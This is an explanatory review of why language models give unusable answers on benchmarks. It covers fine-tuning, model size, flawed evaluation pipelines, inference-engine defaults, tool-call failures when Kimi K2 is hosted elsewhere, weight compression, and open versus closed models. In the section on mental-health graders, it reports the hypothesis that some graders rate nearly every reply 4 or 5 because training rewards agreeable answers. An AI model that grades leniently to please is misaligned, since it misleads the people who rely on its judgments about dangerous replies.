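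| Evolla 10B | Protein, open | 0% | 23.0% |

The pass rate and the valid rate measure different things. BioMedGPT-R1 never followed the required layout but still scored 31.8%, so the scorer must have found answers in many of its responses.

Specialist training could weaken a model's ability to follow format instructions. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the example responses more probable, and the same weights determine both the content and the format of its replies. If every example answers a protein question in prose, each adjustment also makes prose more probable. No example penalizes the model for writing prose when the prompt requests numbered entries, so after enough adjustments the tendency to write prose can outweigh the instruction. Researchers call the loss of earlier skills through later training catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing general instruction-following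 examples into the specialist data.

The pass rates fit this account, but they don't isolate specialist training as the cause. Rong and colleagues did not test the general models that the specialist ones were built on. The specialist models are also the smallest in the table, and InternVL3, a much larger general model, did almost as badly. The evidence from medicine doesn't isolate the cause either. OpenBioLLM's low valid rates fit the account, but Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, was also below 60% in the same test. Meditron never had any instruction tuning that specialist training could have erased.

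The prompt may have caused some of the failures. It lists five steps for thinking about the problem, from analyzing the protein to giving the answer, before it specifies the two entries. One response from Evolla has headings that closely follow those steps and gives the two requested entries under the last heading, but Rong and colleagues print it as an example of a model using its own format. The answer entry is a full sentence that names option D, so a human reader could easily mark it.

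Rong and colleagues then added one worked example to the prompt. EvoLlama's pass rate rose to at least 98.5% on every task, and its accuracy rose from 24.3% to 30.0%, so it could still produce the format after its specialist training. Evolla's pass rate rose to between 1.5% and 35.5%, but its accuracy stayed at about 23%. That is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that Evolla didn't know the answers and that better formatting would do little to improve its accuracy.

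### The same model before and after fine-tuning

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *From Surveys to Narratives* by measuring failure rates before and after fine-tuning. They wanted models to reflect the values of ten cultures, so they trained a separate version for each culture on answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. They then asked the models to classify texts, mostly social media posts, for instance as offensive or not offensive.

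Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave invalid replies 21.8% of the time in its base version and 22.6% in its tuned version. Survey training cut these rates to 14.1% and 13.2%, and adding Wikipedia articles about each culture cut them to 13.0% and 12.0%. The survey examples had the same layout as the test prompts, with a "Question" heading followed by an "Answer" heading, but did not contain the classification task. In the invalid replies that Adilazuarda and colleagues print, the model copies or continues the post instead of choosing an option. The model probably learned from the survey examples to put a short choice after "Answer".

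The models, questions and prompts were otherwise the same, so the fine-tuning very likely caused the drop. Task scores did not always improve when the models gave more usable answers. The base Llama's F1 score rose from 23.8 to 27.2, but the tuned Llama's fell from 30.0 to 28.0. The tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B stopped giving invalid replies, but their scores fell by 1.2 and 0.6 points. Adilazuarda and colleagues reasonably conclude that the survey data improved instruction following but not necessarily the models' understanding of culture.

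Oddly, the base and tuned versions of Llama had almost the same failure rate at the start. The published code sends the prompt without a chat template, which may have removed the tuned version's advantage.

The same study also seems to show forgetting. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained some versions only on short stories about social norms, with explanations but without the "Question" and "Answer" headings. They then tested these versions on MMLU, where the three tuned models had previously given no invalid replies.

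| Model | Invalid after stories alone | Invalid after stories and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 72.3% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned | 10.1% | 0% |

These figures suggest that narrow training can destroy a model's habit of following a format and that a suitable mixture of examples can preserve it. The exact size of the results for stories alone is unreliable, because the table's caption describes them as "purposely inflated". The MMLU scores fit this conclusion. Gemma's F1 was 8.1 after training on stories alone, well below the roughly 25 expected from guessing, and 55.2 after training on both.

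### Model size

Comparing models within one family seems a good way to isolate the effect of size, since a developer is likely to use similar data and methods for all of them. Lim and Lim's results for two families show how reliable such comparisons are. The table gives failure rates on MMLU-Pro without worked examples.

| Model | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 94% | 99% |
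| Qwen 1.5B | 86% | 93% |
| Qwen 3B | 93% | 81% |
| Qwen 7B | 15% | 1% |
| Qwen 14B | 3% | 12% |
| Qwen 32B | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen 72B | 15% | 31% |
| Llama 1B | 11% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 10% | 16% |
| Llama 8B | 85% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 89% |

The effect of model size differs between families. Among Qwen models, only those with at least about 7 billion parameters followed the instruction reliably, but Llama's two smallest models did far better than its larger ones. Other families show no effect of size. OLMo 2 failed on less than 4% of questions with letters at both 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, while Phi-3 failed on practically all of them at both 3.8 billion and 14 billion.

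Training also varies within a model family. Meta trained the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 differently from the 8B and 70B models of Llama 3.1, which it released earlier. The reversal in the table could therefore be due to changes in training rather than smaller size.

Failure rates can fall considerably without any increase in model size, as they did across three successive versions of Mistral 7B. With letters, the rate fell from 75% to 66% to 31%, and with Roman numerals from 97% to 80% to 42%. Something the developer changed between versions must have caused the drop, but the comparison does not show what.

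Large models can still fail when instructions become more complicated. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Abilities of Language Models Using Knowledge Tasks* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested open models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on existing benchmark questions with an added step, such as writing the correct answer backwards or sorting the wrong options. It found that even large models failed to follow simple instructions. Two computer scientists who tried 75 of the tasks got 99% and 95% of them right, so unclear wording was not the cause. The models' errors include usable answers that are wrong, so the result is better evidence about instruction following in general than about failure rates.

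### Clean format and poor judgment

Training that produces well-formatted output does not necessarily produce good answers. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested seven open language models as graders of chatbots' replies to people who wanted mental-health support, companionship or coaching. Each grader had to write out its reasoning and then a JSON record with six scores from 0 to 5 and a yes-or-no flag for a crisis. Six of the seven models failed in one of two ways.

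Three models often failed to follow the format. The test program could read only 22% of the records from Llama 3.1 8B, 47% from Mistral Nemo and 56% from Gemma 2 9B. Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 almost always wrote valid records but were useless as graders for finding dangerous replies. They gave nearly every reply a 4 or 5 and caught between 0% and 2% of the safety failures that a panel of three closed models had identified.

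Keeman and Keeman describe this as a trade-off and attribute the lenient scores to training that rewards agreeable answers. The explanation is plausible, but seven models from different developers can't establish it. The three with poor formatting all date from mid-2024 and the others are newer, so formatting may have improved with time. A model can also do both, since Gemma 4 26B wrote clean records and caught 31% of the failures on a subset of replies that a psychologist had also rated. The panel is an imperfect standard too, since Keeman and Keeman found one of its members far too lenient.

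Keeman and Keeman then fine-tuned Gemma 4 26B on about 2,800 graded examples. The first attempt improved the model's detection of safety failures but introduced a new format error. The crisis flag came last in the record, after six scores, and the model closed the record before reaching it on nearly every item. Its agreement with the training target on crises (Cohen's kappa) fell from 0.65 before fine-tuning to 0.03 after. In the next version, they moved the flag earlier, and agreement rose to 0.84, with 99.4% of records readable.

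Identically trained models can fail at different rates if they are compressed differently. When Keeman and Keeman compressed a fine-tuned model to about 4 bits per weight, it cut off about 16% of its records partway through. At 8 bits, 99.7% of its records were clean. Lim and Lim ran all their models at 4 bits, so compression may have added to the failures they attribute to training. But compression would not explain why the same models did so much better with numbers than with letters.

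## How much of the failure rate comes from the test set-up?

Changing the evaluation pipeline can reduce a model's failures on a benchmark from nearly every question to almost none. The most detailed evidence is Berriche and colleagues' audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. With the published pipeline of one of them, CyberMetric, four open models gave no usable answer to most of the 500 questions. When Berriche and colleagues re-ran all eight benchmarks with a standard pipeline, 99.98% of multiple-choice responses and 97.87% of responses to open-ended tasks contained an answer.

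The set-up therefore accounts for nearly all the multiple-choice failures in that audit, in the sense that the models gave answers once it changed. However, the re-run used a judge model that accepts an answer in any form, so a paragraph written in reply to a request for one letter no longer counted as a failure. The result doesn't establish that the models would have followed the original format instructions.

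Many companies run the same open model weights on their own servers with different software, and a mistake in that software can look like a fault in the model.

### A score in five stages

Berriche and colleagues tested ten models on 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. Two of the models are closed, four are general open models and four are open models adapted for cybersecurity. The audit describes the score of model m as the result of five nested steps:

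score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

A benchmark starts with a set of questions and correct answers (D). It turns the questions into prompts (P), runs the model with particular settings, such as a token budget (I), extracts and marks the answers (E), and combines the marks into one score (A). A fault at any stage can change the score even when the model is the same. Berriche and colleagues found 15 kinds of fault, and every benchmark they examined had at least two.

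Berriche and colleagues compared the documentation with the published code for nine settings in each of the eight benchmarks. The documentation left out 36 of the 72 settings and contradicted the code on another eight.

Testers can study faults in E and A by re-scoring, which applies a new rule to stored responses. Any change in the score must then come from the rule. Studying faults in P and I requires re-generation, where the model answers the questions again. Re-generation is weaker evidence about a single cause, because testers often change several settings at once.

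### A placeholder in the prompt

CyberMetric's prompt ends with the instruction "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'". X stands for the letter of the chosen option, but four models did not treat X as a placeholder.

| Model | Typical response | Share of responses | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec 8B | Empty | 98% | 1.0% | 85.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Copies "ANSWER: X" | 81% | 4.0% | 95.2% |
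| Primus-Nemotron 70B | Empty | 80% | 19.2% | 93.4% |
| Primus-Merged 8B | Continues the instruction | 69% | 17.2% | 86.0% |

The other six models scored between 86.4% and 96.8% with the same prompt. None of the rejected responses contained an answer, so a more tolerant extractor would not have found one. Gemma 4's response complies with a literal reading of the instruction.

Berriche and colleagues blame the placeholder for all four cases. The evidence is good for Gemma 4, which copied the placeholder, and for Primus-Merged, which continued the instruction. It is weaker for the two models that returned nothing, because the re-run also required open models to generate at least 50 tokens. That setting was meant to prevent empty responses and may explain part of their recovery.

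### Responses that end before the answer

A stop sequence is a string of characters that makes the test program end the response. RedSage-Bench, another of the eight benchmarks, uses a line break as its stop sequence. This works for a model that answers with a letter and then starts a new line, but Qwen3.6 35B reasons first, and its reasoning contains a line break before any answer. Every response came out empty, and the model scored 0.0%. After Berriche and colleagues changed the settings, it scored 85.9%.

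That gain came from three changes made together: removing the stop sequence, raising the token budget from 100 to 2,048, and deleting the reasoning before looking for an answer. Removing the stop sequence alone might have recovered much less, because with a budget of 100 tokens many responses would probably still have ended in the middle of the reasoning.

SecEval limits responses to five tokens, which is enough for a few letters. Berriche and colleagues ran the closed model GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejects any limit below 16. All 2,189 requests returned an error message. The test program stored these messages as responses, and the extractor found letters from A to D in some of them, which produced a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

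The same five-token limit probably affected GPT-OSS 20B, an open model that also reasons before it answers. It scored 0.4% on SecEval originally and 72.6% in the re-run. The audit does not list it among the models affected by the limit, but five tokens would leave no room for an answer after the reasoning.

### Sampling settings

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks unlikely tokens. The CyberMetric paper specifies sampling at temperature 1.0, but its code sets no temperature, and Berriche and colleagues treat the code's behaviour as greedy decoding.

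Switching from greedy decoding to sampling raised Primus-Merged's score from 17.2% to 57.2%. Of its 500 answers, 237 changed from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong. In the example Berriche and colleagues print, the model continues the instruction under greedy decoding but produces "ANSWER: A" with sampling.

Sampling raised Primus-Nemotron's score by 11.4 points and changed no other model's score by more than three. Both models whose scores changed were among the four that had trouble with the placeholder. Sampling therefore seems to have mattered mainly where the prompt made a model about as likely to continue the instruction as to answer it. With the standard prompt, Primus-Merged scored 86.0% under greedy decoding.

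### One set of responses, three marks

RedSage-Bench's code marks each response in three ways: exact match, a pattern that looks for an option letter, and prefix match, which requires only that the response begin with the correct answer. Its developers do not say which is official. The first three score columns below come from the same stored responses. The last is the average over the benchmark's five tasks in the re-run, for which the models wrote new responses.

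| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Primus-Merged 8B | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% | 75.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 8B | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.1% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% | 84.7% |

An exact-match extractor would have rejected at least 79.7% of Primus-Merged's responses even though they began with the correct letter, because they then continued in prose. RedSage-Qwen3, which comes from the benchmark's own developers, scored only 10.8% under one of their three rules.

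A more tolerant rule was not enough for Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS's 25.5% is about what guessing among four options would give, so the pattern was probably matching stray letters. Both models scored about 85% or more only after they were rerun with different settings.

Errors in extracting answers also lowered some scores. In one task from SECURE, a benchmark about industrial control systems and software flaws, Primus-Merged gave an explanation or repeated the list of options in 950 of 1,072 responses. The extractor took the first option letter it found, which could be the "A" at the top of the list. Accuracy was 11.4%, compared with 78.5% in the re-run. SECURE's developers had not released an extractor, so Berriche and colleagues wrote their own reconstruction, and a different one might have done better.

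### What standardising does to the rankings

In the re-run, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma 4 rose three to seven places on each of the eight benchmarks. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47 on a 100-question part of MMLU, 0.03 (almost no relation) on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six.

The count of nine models leaves out the two largest faults. The "original" ranking for RedSage-Bench already uses Qwen3.6's responses without the newline stop, and the rank changes published for SecEval are correct only if GPT-5.4 starts from its repaired score of 81.4%. If GPT-5.4 had started from its actual original score of 0.3%, it would have risen nine places, and all ten models would have moved at least three places on some benchmark.

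The choice of questions does not explain the shifts in ranking. Berriche and colleagues randomly resampled the questions 5,000 times and recalculated the rankings each time. Every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples. They did not generate repeat responses from the models, so the effect of randomness in generation is unknown.

On five of the eight benchmarks, new responses reordered the models more than new extraction did. The contrast was greatest on AthenaBench, where the rank correlation was 0.34 when only the responses changed and 0.99 when only the extraction changed. Storing the original responses would not be enough to repair such a benchmark, because those responses do not contain the missing answers.

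The standard pipeline uses GPT-5.4 as the judge, although it is also one of the ten models tested. This seems to have had little effect on the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-marked every model's stored responses except its own and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6% of verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher under its own marking than under Claude's. Human annotators checked 120 of the hardest cases and found the judge right in 113.

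A more serious limitation is that all eight benchmarks concern cybersecurity. Line breaks, token budgets and placeholders work the same way in tests on other subjects, but the audit cannot show how common such faults are there. The standard pipeline is also one of several reasonable choices. For example, it added chat templates where some of the original code had none, but the audit did not test that change separately.

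### The same weights in different software

An inference engine is a program that loads a model's weights and generates text. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models in six engines, keeping the weights, prompts, hardware and greedy decoding the same across engines. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, scored 78.5% on GSM8K in the reference engine and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular package for running models on personal computers.

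Two hidden defaults explain much of this gap. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to every prompt, even though the prompt already had one. Removing the duplicate raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable once they have appeared. The penalty is poorly suited to arithmetic because a solution has to repeat the same numbers. Turning it off raised the score by 11.7 points.

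Pape and colleagues report accuracy rather than failure rates, so some of the lost points may be wrong answers rather than unusable ones. Other differences between engines, such as the order in which they add up rounded numbers, raised or lowered scores by up to a few points. These differences are harder to remove because they come from the methods that make the engines fast.

Readers often cannot check which engine a study used. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 papers from major conferences from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers without code, only 36% named the engine.

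### Debugging Kimi K2

The clearest account of how hosting software breaks a model's output concerns Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 is designed to make tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something, such as search the web. The receiving program can use a tool call only if it names an available tool and supplies the inputs in the right format, much as an extractor can use a reply only if it contains an answer.

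vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match the performance of Moonshot's own service using vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. The test consisted of 4,000 requests, some of which called for a tool.

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM, before fixes | vLLM, after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
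| Invalid tool calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Share of calls invalid | 0% | 12% | 24% |

The engineer found three faults:

- **A missing marker.** A chat prompt should end with a marker that opens the model's turn. Kimi K2's template added this marker only if the engine asked for it, but vLLM dropped the request because of a security rule about which settings it passes on. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
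- **A garbled history.** When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, a different kind of data. The template expected text, so it pasted the programming code for the list into the prompt.
- **A strict parser.** The parser, which extracts tool calls from the response, expected identifiers such as "functions.search:2". The model sometimes wrote "search:2", often after seeing similar identifiers earlier in the conversation. The parser then crashed and discarded the whole call.

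The first fault caused most of the failures, which disappeared when the engineer built the prompt outside vLLM and sent it in finished form. The vLLM article gives only the totals before and after all the fixes, not a count for each one. The final totals in its text, 971 valid and 316 invalid calls, differ slightly from those in its table.

After the fixes, the number of valid calls more than quadrupled, but the share of invalid calls also doubled. Before the fixes, the model usually replied in plain text instead of attempting a call, and such replies do not count as invalid calls. Someone who looked only at the failure rate would have concluded that the fixes had made things worse.

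The engineer traced the remaining errors to the model, which sometimes called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were unavailable for the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. The model's weights alone would therefore not achieve the service's perfect record.

### Results by host

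The 4,000 requests come from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test the company created after users complained that Kimi K2's tool calls worked better with some hosts than with others. The test measures how closely a host's version of the model matches Moonshot's service in deciding when to call a tool, expressed as an F1 score. It also measures the share of attempted calls that are valid.

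Results from Moonshot's service vary between runs because of sampling. Repeated runs of the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 had an average F1 of 84%, so Moonshot AI accepts any score above 80%. The table shows selected results from 15 November 2025.

| Host or engine | Agreement (F1) | Tool calls | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Reference | 1,274 | 0% |
| DeepInfra | Above 80% | 1,365 | 0% |
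| Fireworks | Above 80% | 1,453 | 0% |
| Chutes | Above 80% | 1,271 | 3.3% |
| vLLM | Above 80% | 1,325 | 24.0% |
| SGLang | Above 80% | 1,269 | 26.9% |
| Baseten | Above 80% | 1,243 | 27.5% |
| Together | Above 80% | 1,266 | 28.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 0% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 15.5% |

In the full results, every host or engine except Nebius had an invalid-call rate either below 4% or between 24% and 28%. This gap suggests a single difference between the two groups. The most likely one is constrained decoding, which vLLM lacked and Moonshot recommends to hosts, but the results do not show which hosts used it.

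Groq's results show why the test needs both measures, since all its tool calls were valid but it disagreed too often with Moonshot's service about when to make one. Hosts' results also varied between models. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length, DeepInfra's share of invalid calls rose from zero to 13.1%, while Together's fell from 28.0% to 15.4%.

Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard, so a low agreement score shows that a host's output differs from Moonshot's, not that it is wrong. *DiFR* (2025), which compared public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a local copy, similarly warns that output may differ from the reference because the host uses another chat template, even if the quality is just as good. This objection applies less to the count of invalid calls, because a call to a tool that does not exist is useless by any standard.

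Moonshot AI later extended the verifier to other kinds of task. It added AIME 2025, for example, because the long solutions expose compression errors that short tests miss. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd benchmark scores users had noticed came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces the recommended temperature when the model reasons.

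### Compression and service errors

Hosts often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. Compression cut off some of the records in Keeman and Keeman's test, and large losses also appear on AIME 2025. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) discusses AIME results for GPT-OSS 120B from eleven hosts, each based on 32 runs. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%. CompactifAI, which sells a heavily compressed version, scored 36.7%, although it had advertised the original accuracy. *Token Arena* (2026) also links differences between 19 services running GPT-OSS 120B to compressed versions, but gives the gap on AIME 2025 as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another.

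Outdated software was another cause besides compression. Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0% because its old version of vLLM ignored the setting for how much the model should reason and used the medium level for every request. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure reached 93.3%. Willison reported both scores within five days, so even a result that names the host can soon be out of date.

These accuracy scores do not show how many answers were unusable. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, lists failures that would count directly towards the failure rate. Epoch AI sent the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, to several open models through different hosts. It retried each failed request up to three times and marked it as wrong if it still failed.

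Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty or incomplete responses before reaching the token limit, or applied a lower limit than they advertised. A few responses took longer than the ten minutes allowed. The only listed problem that looks like a fault in the model's own text generation is endless repetition, which Epoch AI describes as rare.

Epoch AI concludes that the choice of host is the largest source of variation in scores, especially for open models. Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the more established Qwen3. Failure rates measured in the first weeks after a release are therefore particularly likely to reflect faults that hosts later fix. Epoch AI does not count service errors as wrong answers in its public results, and except in extreme cases it publishes a score only when no such errors remain.

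## Do open models fail more often than closed ones, and does it change the comparison?

In the best-known comparison from 2023, open models broke the required format about 1.7 times as often as closed ones. In tests from 2025 and 2026, many open models had failure rates at or near zero, and some closed models failed more often than they did. Unusable answers can account for more than half of the accuracy gap between two models when one fails often, but very little of it when both fail on only 1% or 2% of questions.

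### Open and closed models in 2023

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 8 closed and 19 open models as agents, which carry out a task over several turns by issuing commands and reading the results. The eight tasks included querying a database, playing a card game, shopping on a simulated website and moving objects around a simulated house. The table shows how the models' runs ended.

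| End of the run | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Normal completion, whether right or wrong | 61.5% | 39.1% |
| Invalid format | 6.0% | 10.4% |
| Invalid action | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Out of turns, or repeating itself | 24.9% | 36.9% |
| Conversation too long for the model | 3.0% | 0.0% |

An invalid format means the reply broke the required layout, and an invalid action means the layout was right but the task did not allow the command. Liu and colleagues attribute both mainly to poor instruction following. Together, these errors were more than twice as common among open models as among closed ones (24.0% against 10.6%). Format errors account for only 4.4 points of the 22.4-point difference in completed runs, while running out of turns accounts for 12.0.

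Format errors occurred in only three of the eight tasks, ending 53.3% of database runs, 38.5% of card games and 17.2% of shopping runs. The database task had a strict format check and gave the model no second attempt. Even GPT-4 sometimes failed the check. In one case it explained how to write a database command and showed a generic template, but never issued the command. Liu and colleagues suspect that models fall back on a layout from their training when the requested one is similar but not identical.

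The size of the difference in format errors between open and closed models is uncertain. The average over all 27 models should lie between the two groups' rates, 6.0% and 10.4%, but the rates by task imply an average of about 14% if each task counts equally, or 19% if each test problem does. The two breakdowns therefore do not seem to use the same counts, and the gap between them is at least as large as the gap between open and closed models.

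Unusable replies explain only part of the gap in scores. Closed models averaged 2.15 on the benchmark's overall scale, about four times the open models' average of 0.51, but completed only 1.6 times as many runs. Much of the gap therefore probably arose in runs that ended normally. The comparison also mixes openness with model size, because Liu and colleagues lacked the computing power to run open models with more than 70 billion parameters.

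### Reasoning modes in both groups

Two years later, Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, found no invalid outputs from several open models. They tested whether models can check claims containing numbers against written evidence. They took some claims unchanged from fact-checking websites and altered the numbers in others, such as by changing "4%" to "-4%". The model had to label each claim true or false in JSON.

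The study used three prompts: one without examples, one with two ordinary examples and one with examples of altered claims. Some models ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before answering. The table shows the share of invalid outputs.

| Model | Group | No examples | Two examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B | Open | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
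| Qwen3 32B | Open | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | Open | 2.52% | 0.33% | 0.80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | Open | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, reasoning | Open | 6.98% | 1.12% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 | Closed | 0.00% | 0.00% | Not tested |
| o3 | Closed | 0.02% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 0.02% | 0.79% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Closed | 3.29% | 1.55% | 4.36% |

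The three models tested both with and without reasoning failed more often with it under every prompt. Because each model's weights were the same in both tests, this is better evidence about the effect of reasoning than a comparison between different models. But reasoning does not always cause failures, since GPT-5 and o3 also reason before they answer and almost never failed.

Long reasoning may have prevented some models from reaching an answer. In one response to a claim about health insurance for veterans, Qwen3 wrote nearly 7,000 tokens of reasoning and repeated the number "23,000" 198 times. Aarnes and Setty do not break the invalid outputs down by cause, so it is unclear how many came from such loops.

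Aarnes and Setty ran all the models with a JSON output setting, which some software enforces with constrained decoding, so the zeros do not show that every open model would follow a format instruction unaided. Having no invalid outputs also doesn't mean a model is accurate. Llama 3.2 1B always gave a valid label, but without examples in the prompt it was right on only 5.7% of the unaltered false claims, so it must have labelled the rest true.

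### Thirty-two models on responsibility and blame

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), who are not the developers of xFinder, made the broadest recent comparison in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They gave 32 models short stories in which something goes wrong and asked how responsible or blameworthy a character was. The valid answers were "high", "medium", "low" and "no". Each model answered 7,639 questions under four prompts, which asked for an immediate answer, step-by-step reasoning, a review of a first answer, or an analysis based on psychological theory.

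Across all models and prompts, 98.49% of responses were usable. The table gives valid rates for selected models on the responsibility questions.

| Model | Immediate answer | Step by step | Review | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (closed) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open) | 99.97% | 100% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open) | 100% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
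| DeepSeek-R1 70B (open) | 99.9% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 100% | 87.8% | 86.3% | 91.9% |
| InternLM2.5 1.8B (open) | 100% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 90.7% |

Larger open models mostly matched the closed ones. Some smaller ones matched them only when the prompt asked for an immediate answer. Llama 3.1 8B never failed under that prompt but failed on about one question in eight when it had to reason first. The worst case was Qwen2 1.5B, whose published averages imply it failed on about a third of the responsibility questions under the step-by-step prompt.

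The extractor may have hidden some failures. It first looks for a label in a LaTeX box; otherwise it takes the last label that appears as a separate word in the response. One of the labels is "no", so an unfinished response containing "there was no warning" could count as a valid answer. This would affect wordy models most, whether open or closed.

Yu and colleagues grouped the models by how they accessed them. Their "closed-source" group of nine includes three models with public weights, Kimi K2.5, MiMo v2.5 and Step 3.7 Flash, because the team used them through the makers' own services. Kimi and MiMo gave a usable answer every time. Step failed to give one on about 1.4% of responsibility questions.

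Moving these three models to the open group changes the accuracy comparison considerably. The three averaged 55.6% on responsibility and 53.7% on blame, while the six models that are actually closed averaged 53.9% and 52.1%. The other 23 open models averaged 38.6% and 34.8%. Those 23 range from 0.5 to 120 billion parameters, and accuracy rose strongly with size. The published gap between "open" and "closed" models therefore largely reflects model size.

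High failure rates can also come from a few models of both kinds, such as the open Qwen3 30B and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 in Temkit's study.

### Scores for following instructions and for structured output

Few studies publish failure rates for the largest open models of 2026, but scores on instruction-following tests are available. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write documents that met a list of constraints. In the structured tasks, each constraint, such as "write this section in German" or "use the word 'tournament' at least three times", applied to one section of a given outline. In the flat tasks, there was no outline and every constraint applied to the whole document. Scores range from 0 to 1 and reflect the share of constraints met, and the overall score weights the two kinds of task equally.

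| Model | Group | Structured | Flat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | Open | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
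| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Closed | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Two open models had the highest overall scores, and the lowest scores came from small or older models, both open and closed. The leading open models ranked highest because of their scores on the flat tasks; on the structured tasks, GPT-5.5 tied with Kimi K3. Flat scores do not reflect only general ability. GPT-5 nano was one of the two weakest models on structured tasks but matched GPT-5.5 on flat ones, at 0.71. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, but their flat scores differ by 0.18, which suggests that later training can matter more than whether the weights are public.

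The exact scores depend on a fairly lenient judge. Programs check some constraints, but a language model, Gemma 4 31B, decides whether the document covers the required content. Goldstein and colleagues compared Gemma's judgments with those of human annotators on 305 cases, and Gemma accepted 45 of the 78 responses that the humans rejected. The researchers did not test whether this leniency favours open or closed models.

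LIFT's results are good evidence that open models are not generally worse than closed ones at following instructions. But its scores, like IFBench's, are not failure rates, and they do not show how often Kimi K3 would give an unusable answer on a knowledge benchmark.

A benchmark from the University of Waterloo seems to point the other way. The University of Waterloo's *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times* reports that the most advanced models reached about 75% accuracy in producing structured output such as JSON, and that open models were closer to 65%. The underlying paper, by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, shows that these figures measure much more than format. For text formats such as JSON,

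score = 0.2 × syntax + 0.8 × keywords,

where syntax is 1 if a program can read the output and 0 otherwise, and keywords is the share of required elements that are present. For output with a visual result, such as web pages and diagrams,

score = 0.2 × syntax + 0.1 × keywords + 0.7 × visual questions,

where the last term is the share of questions about the resulting image that the output satisfies.

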